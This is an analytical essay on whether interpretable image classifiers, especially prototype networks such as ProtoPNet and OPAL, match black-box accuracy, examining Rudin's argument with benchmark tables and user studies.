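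A newer model shows exactly how much each part of an object contributed to its output. The model in *Keeping Parts Honest* (Tomczyk, Collyer-Hoar and Williams, 2026) divides a bird into parts such as the head and wings, and processes each part separately with a deep network. The score for a species is the sum of contributions from single parts and pairs of parts, and no contribution depends on pixels outside its own part or pair. In a pilot study, 33 people saw explanations for four possible species and picked the one they thought was correct. Their choice matched the model's in 51.5 percent of trials, compared with 38.4 percent for Grad-CAM, a common heatmap method.

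This is only indirect evidence that people could predict the model, because the researchers asked them for the true species and afterwards counted how many answers matched the model's. Each percentage is based on 99 answers. When people judged whether a single prediction was right, they did better with Grad-CAM, at 64.6 percent correct against 53.4 percent, where guessing would give 50 percent.

Understanding what a deep network's features measure takes much longer. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), participants took an average of 25 minutes to describe two units extracted from a vision network, one that responded to bare branches and one to water, and to predict how strongly each would respond to parts of new pictures. At that rate, a person would need more than 400 hours to go through the 2,048 features that BagNet computes for each patch.

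## Is perception an exception to the claim that interpretable models cost no accuracy?

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018), Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability necessarily trade off. She makes the claim mainly for structured data with meaningful features. For example, three rules about a defendant's age, sex and past offences predicted re-arrest in a Florida county about as well as COMPAS, a commercial model with more than 130 factors. She is more cautious about computer vision, where she grants that deep learning has brought major gains and that interpretability is harder to define. But she says that "some forms of interpretability" can be built in there without losing accuracy.

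That wording allows exceptions, since a trade-off in one field would not make trade-offs necessary everywhere. Her later statements are stronger. In *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021), Rudin, Chen and colleagues write that interpretable models can solve even the most difficult vision benchmarks. They define an interpretable model as one that obeys field-specific constraints that make the model, its predictions or the data easier for people to understand. For tables, this usually means using few features. They say the definition changes for raw data such as pixels, where a network that gives visual explanations may be enough. In her 2021 slides, *Interpretable Neural Networks for Computer Vision*, Rudin recommends decision trees, linear models and short scoring sheets for tables, and interpretable neural networks for raw data.

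Rudin doesn't claim that a tree or a linear classifier on raw pixels should match a convolutional network. She and her colleagues ask whether anyone would call an image classifier interpretable just because it used only a few pixels. The low scores of fully transparent classifiers on photographs contradict her claim that interpretable models lose no accuracy only if "interpretable" means that a person can read every step.

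### The argument from many good models

Rudin offers a technical reason to expect accurate interpretable models in many fields. For a given dataset, the Rashomon set contains every model that is almost as accurate as the best one:

R = {f : error(f) ≤ lowest error + ε}

The name comes from a film in which witnesses give different accounts of the same event. If I is the set of interpretable models, the argument runs as follows:

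1. A finite dataset usually fits many different models about equally well, so R is large.
2. A large R often contains an interpretable model, so R and I overlap.
3. Interpretable networks have matched black boxes on image benchmarks, so R and I overlap for images too.

As evidence that R is large, Rudin points out that random forests, neural networks and other methods often perform about equally well on the same data. When she helped predict failures in New York's electrical grid, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1 percent on a fixed dataset. On CIFAR-10 pixels, however, even a random forest is 47 points less accurate than convolutional networks. Rudin concedes in an appendix to her paper that the choice of algorithm matters for images and speech.

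Many different deep networks are about equally accurate on images. For example, the transformer and the convolutional network came within half a point of each other on ImageNet. A defender can therefore argue that R is still large for images, but this variety doesn't help the defender's case much, because the networks might all be equally hard to read.

A large R doesn't guarantee an interpretable model either. In the two-by-two pictures of bars, infinitely many neural networks label all four pictures correctly. No linear classifier does, but a decision tree with three tests does. Whether R and I overlap there depends on whether I includes trees, not on how many networks are accurate. Rudin hedges the step from a large R to an interpretable model with "often" and "probably". Rudin and colleagues cite work by Semenova and others that found interpretable models to be more likely when R is large,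 which is weaker than showing that one exists.

Another defence is that accurate interpretable models exist but are hard to find. Rudin criticises a graph from DARPA, the US defence research agency, that shows accuracy falling as models become easier to explain. The graph has no units and no data behind it, and she asks whether it would be fair to compare a 1984 tree algorithm with a 2018 deep network. She has a point on MNIST, where better training and tests on weighted sums of pixels raised a single tree's accuracy from 88.0 to 96.2 percent. On photographs, though, the more recent Tsetlin machines and logic gate networks also trail far behind deep networks. The defence is also hard to test, because failing to find an accurate interpretable model doesn't prove that none exists.

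### How ProtoPNet scores a picture

The claim that interpretable networks have matched black boxes is easier to check. Rudin's main example is ProtoPNet, which Chen, Li and colleagues (2018) introduced in *This Looks Like That*, with Rudin as a co-author. It classifies a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures:

1. A convolutional backbone turns the picture into a grid of 7 by 7 positions, each with a list of 128 to 512 features.
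2. The network compares every position with each prototype, which is the feature list of one patch from a training picture. Each of the 200 species has ten prototypes.
3. It keeps the best match for each prototype.
4. It multiplies these matches by learned weights and adds them up for each species.

If d is the distance between two feature lists, their similarity is

log((d² + 1) / (d² + ε))

where ε is a small constant. With ε = 0.0001, a squared distance of 0.01 gives a similarity of 4.6, and a squared distance of 1 gives 0.7.

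Rudin's slides show how a photograph of a red-bellied woodpecker is scored. Its head matched a prototype of that species with a similarity of 6.5, which was multiplied by a weight of 1.18 to give 7.7 points. The wing added 5.0 points, and the other prototypes brought the species' total to 32.7, compared with 16.9 for the red-cockaded woodpecker.

Training has three stages. The first adjusts the backbone and the prototypes together, pulling patches towards prototypes of their own species and away from those of others. The second replaces each prototype with the most similar patch from a training picture of the same species, so that people can look at it. The third refits the final weights, with an L1 penalty on the links between prototypes and other species. The penalty makes the network less likely to classify a bird as one species because it lacks the markings of another.

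The final sum is exact and easy to check, but what counts as similar depends on the backbone. In the survey *This looks like what?* (2025), Elhadri, Michalski and colleagues point out that a match doesn't show whether the network compared shape, colour or texture. The box around a matching part can also mislead, because a match in a deep ResNet, unlike BagNet's patch scores, can depend on the whole picture. A "head" match might therefore depend partly on the branch behind the bird.

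### ProtoPNet's accuracy on birds

Chen and colleagues tested ProtoPNet with six backbones and trained each backbone without prototypes on the same pictures:

| Backbone | With prototypes | Without | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 76.1% | 74.6% | +1.5 |
| VGG-19 | 78.0% | 75.1% | +2.9 |
| ResNet-34 | 79.2% | 82.3% | −3.1 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.0% | 81.5% | −3.5 |
| DenseNet-121 | 80.2% | 80.5% | −0.3 |
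| DenseNet-161 | 80.1% | 82.2% | −2.1 |

Adding prototypes raised accuracy for the two weakest backbones and lowered it for the other four. The average loss was 0.8 points, and the best network with prototypes scored 2.1 points lower than the best one without.

Adding the scores of three ProtoPNets raised accuracy to 84.8 percent. Rudin cites this figure alongside those for single black-box networks, which reached at most 82.3 percent, and concludes that an interpretable vision model can be as accurate as a black box. But combining ordinary networks usually raises their accuracy too, so a fair comparison would use three combined backbones. Chen and colleagues instead compared the combined ProtoPNets with other published networks, the best of which reached about 85 percent on similarly cropped images.

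The cropping also matters because it relied on boxes that people had drawn around the birds. On uncropped pictures, three combined ProtoPNets reached 80.8 percent accuracy, while the best published network reached 86.5 percent.

Rudin argues that people can find and fix problems in a model they understand, a practical benefit that benchmarks don't measure. Her slides give an example using 1,136 breast X-rays from 484 patients. A prototype network can match a black box's accuracy on these images while relying on irrelevant parts of them. Radiologists therefore marked the relevant details in 37 images, and her team trained the network to use those details. In preliminary results, it was at least as accurate as the black box. This supports using prototypes to correct a network, although the backbone stayed opaque.

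### A wider comparison in 2026

*OPAL* (Carretero, Angulo and colleagues, 2026) compares a new method, also called OPAL, with eight older prototype methods on images of birds, cars, pets, dogs and flowers. OPAL gives each class five output channels, so a classifier for 200 kinds of bird has 1,000. At every position in the picture, a softmax makes the channels' values sum to one, so one channel's value can rise only if others fall. OPAL then takes each channel's highest value in the picture and predicts the class whose five values have the largest sum. The explanation shows the five places where those values occurred.

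The table gives top-1 accuracy for OPAL, five of the older methods and an ordinary convolutional network, ConvNeXt-Tiny:

| Model | Birds | Cars | Pets | Dogs | Flowers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Tiny, no prototypes | 84.2% | 87.8% | 91.0% | 85.3% | 95.6% |
| ProtoPNet (2019) | 79.2% | 86.1% | 80.9% | 77.4% | 92.1% |
| ProtoTree (2021) | 82.2% | 86.6% | 75.0% | 58.9% | 17.5% |
| TesNet (2021) | 84.6% | 92.6% | 88.7% | 80.7% | 83.4% |
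| PIP-Net (2023) | 84.3% | 88.2% | 92.0% | 80.8% | 91.8% |
| LucidPPN (2025) | 81.5% | 91.6% | 92.1% | 79.5% | 95.0% |
| OPAL (2026) | 85.6% | 90.3% | 92.8% | 86.9% | 96.1% |

The eight older methods were less accurate than ConvNeXt-Tiny in 30 of 40 comparisons, including every one on dogs and flowers. ProtoTree trailed by the most, 78 points on flowers. That looks more like a failure of training than a result of interpretability, because ProtoTree trailed by only two points on birds. No other method trailed by more than 13.6 points.

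Some of the older scores come from papers that used other backbones, which distorts the accuracy differences. For instance, ProtoPNet's 79.2 percent on birds equals the score that Chen and colleagues reported with ResNet-34. It is 5.0 points below ConvNeXt-Tiny but only 3.1 below ResNet-34 without prototypes.

Carretero and colleagues also added OPAL to nine backbones and tested each on all five datasets. OPAL matched or beat the ordinary network in 39 of 45 cases. It gained 2.9 points on average and never lost more than 1.0 point.

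However, some of the ordinary networks look undertrained. The ordinary ResNet-152 scored 76.0 percent on birds, while Chen and colleagues got 81.5 percent from the same design, also on cropped pictures. OPAL's version scored 80.7 percent, 4.7 points above the first figure but 0.8 below the second. On cars, the large ConvNeXt-Base scored 82.1 percent, while the smallest ConvNeXt scored 87.8. All the networks trained for 30 passes with the same settings, which may have suited OPAL better than the ordinary networks.

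Most of OPAL's gain over the ordinary network comes from fixing the links between channels and classes in advance instead of learning them, which an opaque network could also do. In a further experiment, a version that kept the fixed links but replaced the competition and the highest values with plain averages reached 90.1 percent accuracy across the five datasets, compared with 90.3 for full OPAL and 88.8 for the ordinary network. Pointing to five specific places did not reduce accuracy, but it added little.

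On ImageNet, OPAL scored 76.1 percent and ConvNeXt-Tiny 76.7, so adding prototypes lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points. But both scores are almost ten points below that of the best transformer trained on the same images. Nobody seems to have tested whether adding prototypes to a network that accurate would lower its accuracy as little.

### How much of these networks is interpretable?

All these methods keep a deep backbone. The layer that OPAL adds has, on average, 2.4 percent as many weights as the backbone beneath it. A reader can see which five places supported "Maltese dog" but has to guess what the network detected there.

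Automatic tests suggest that such guesses are unreliable. Carretero and colleagues measured how consistently each bird prototype marked the same body part in different pictures. ProtoPNet scored 28 out of 100, OPAL 51 and LucidPPN 71. However, LucidPPN is about four points less accurate than OPAL at classifying birds.

Elhadri and colleagues reviewed 53 papers on prototype models and reached a less favourable conclusion than Rudin. They list uncompetitive accuracy among the reasons people use these models less than black boxes. They also found that training the same model twice can produce different prototypes, and that some prototypes show background or nothing a person would recognise. Adding prototypes can improve accuracy but makes the model harder to read, and nobody knows how to choose the best number.

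Newer designs explain their decisions in words but still depend on an opaque network. *Hierarchical Concept Embedding & Pursuit for Interpretable Image Classification* (Nguyen, Ding and Vidal, 2026) starts from the features of CLIP, a network trained on pictures and text. The method approximates a cat picture's features by adding up a path of concepts: "animal", then what distinguishes mammals from other animals, then what distinguishes cats from other mammals. A linear classifier then labels the picture using only the concept weights. The path is easy to follow and accuracy is competitive with similar methods, but CLIP still determines how strongly a picture matches "mammal".

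### Who thinks perception is an exception?

DARPA's graph implies that accuracy and interpretability trade off in general, which would include perception. According to Rudin, every recent review article she knew of in 2018 implied the same. The best evidence that perception is an exception is that every fully transparent classifier trails far behind convolutional networks on photographs. A single classifier with readable steps from pixel to label would be enough to refute the exception if it came within a point or two of 97 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10.

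Rudin and colleagues argue that perception is no exception once interpretability is defined in a way that suits images. OPAL's results support them on accuracy. If adding prototypes to well-trained backbones, especially the most accurate ones, consistently lowered accuracy, that would be evidence against their view. User studies could also provide evidence against it, because their definition requires that people understand the model more easily. The *HIVE* study already found that people's judgements of similarity hardly correlated with ProtoTree's. Carretero and colleagues checked OPAL's explanations with automatic scores and example pictures, but not with users.

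A third view is that the question can't be answered until someone specifies how much of the model must be transparent. Lipton's distinction between simulatability and other kinds of transparency and Rudin's own description of a spectrum from fully transparent to lightly constrained models both suggest this. In terms of the earlier argument, R stays the same while I grows as the requirement loosens. On ImageNet, a linear classifier on fixed scattering filters is 59 points less accurate than the best transformer, while OPAL is 0.6 points less accurate than its own backbone.

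This view would be weaker if a fully transparent classifier were as accurate as the black boxes, because the choice of definition would then not affect accuracy. Experiments with users could also settle which definition to use. If people caught more of a model's mistakes only when they could read every step, a prototype layer on an opaque backbone would not be enough to make the model interpretable.
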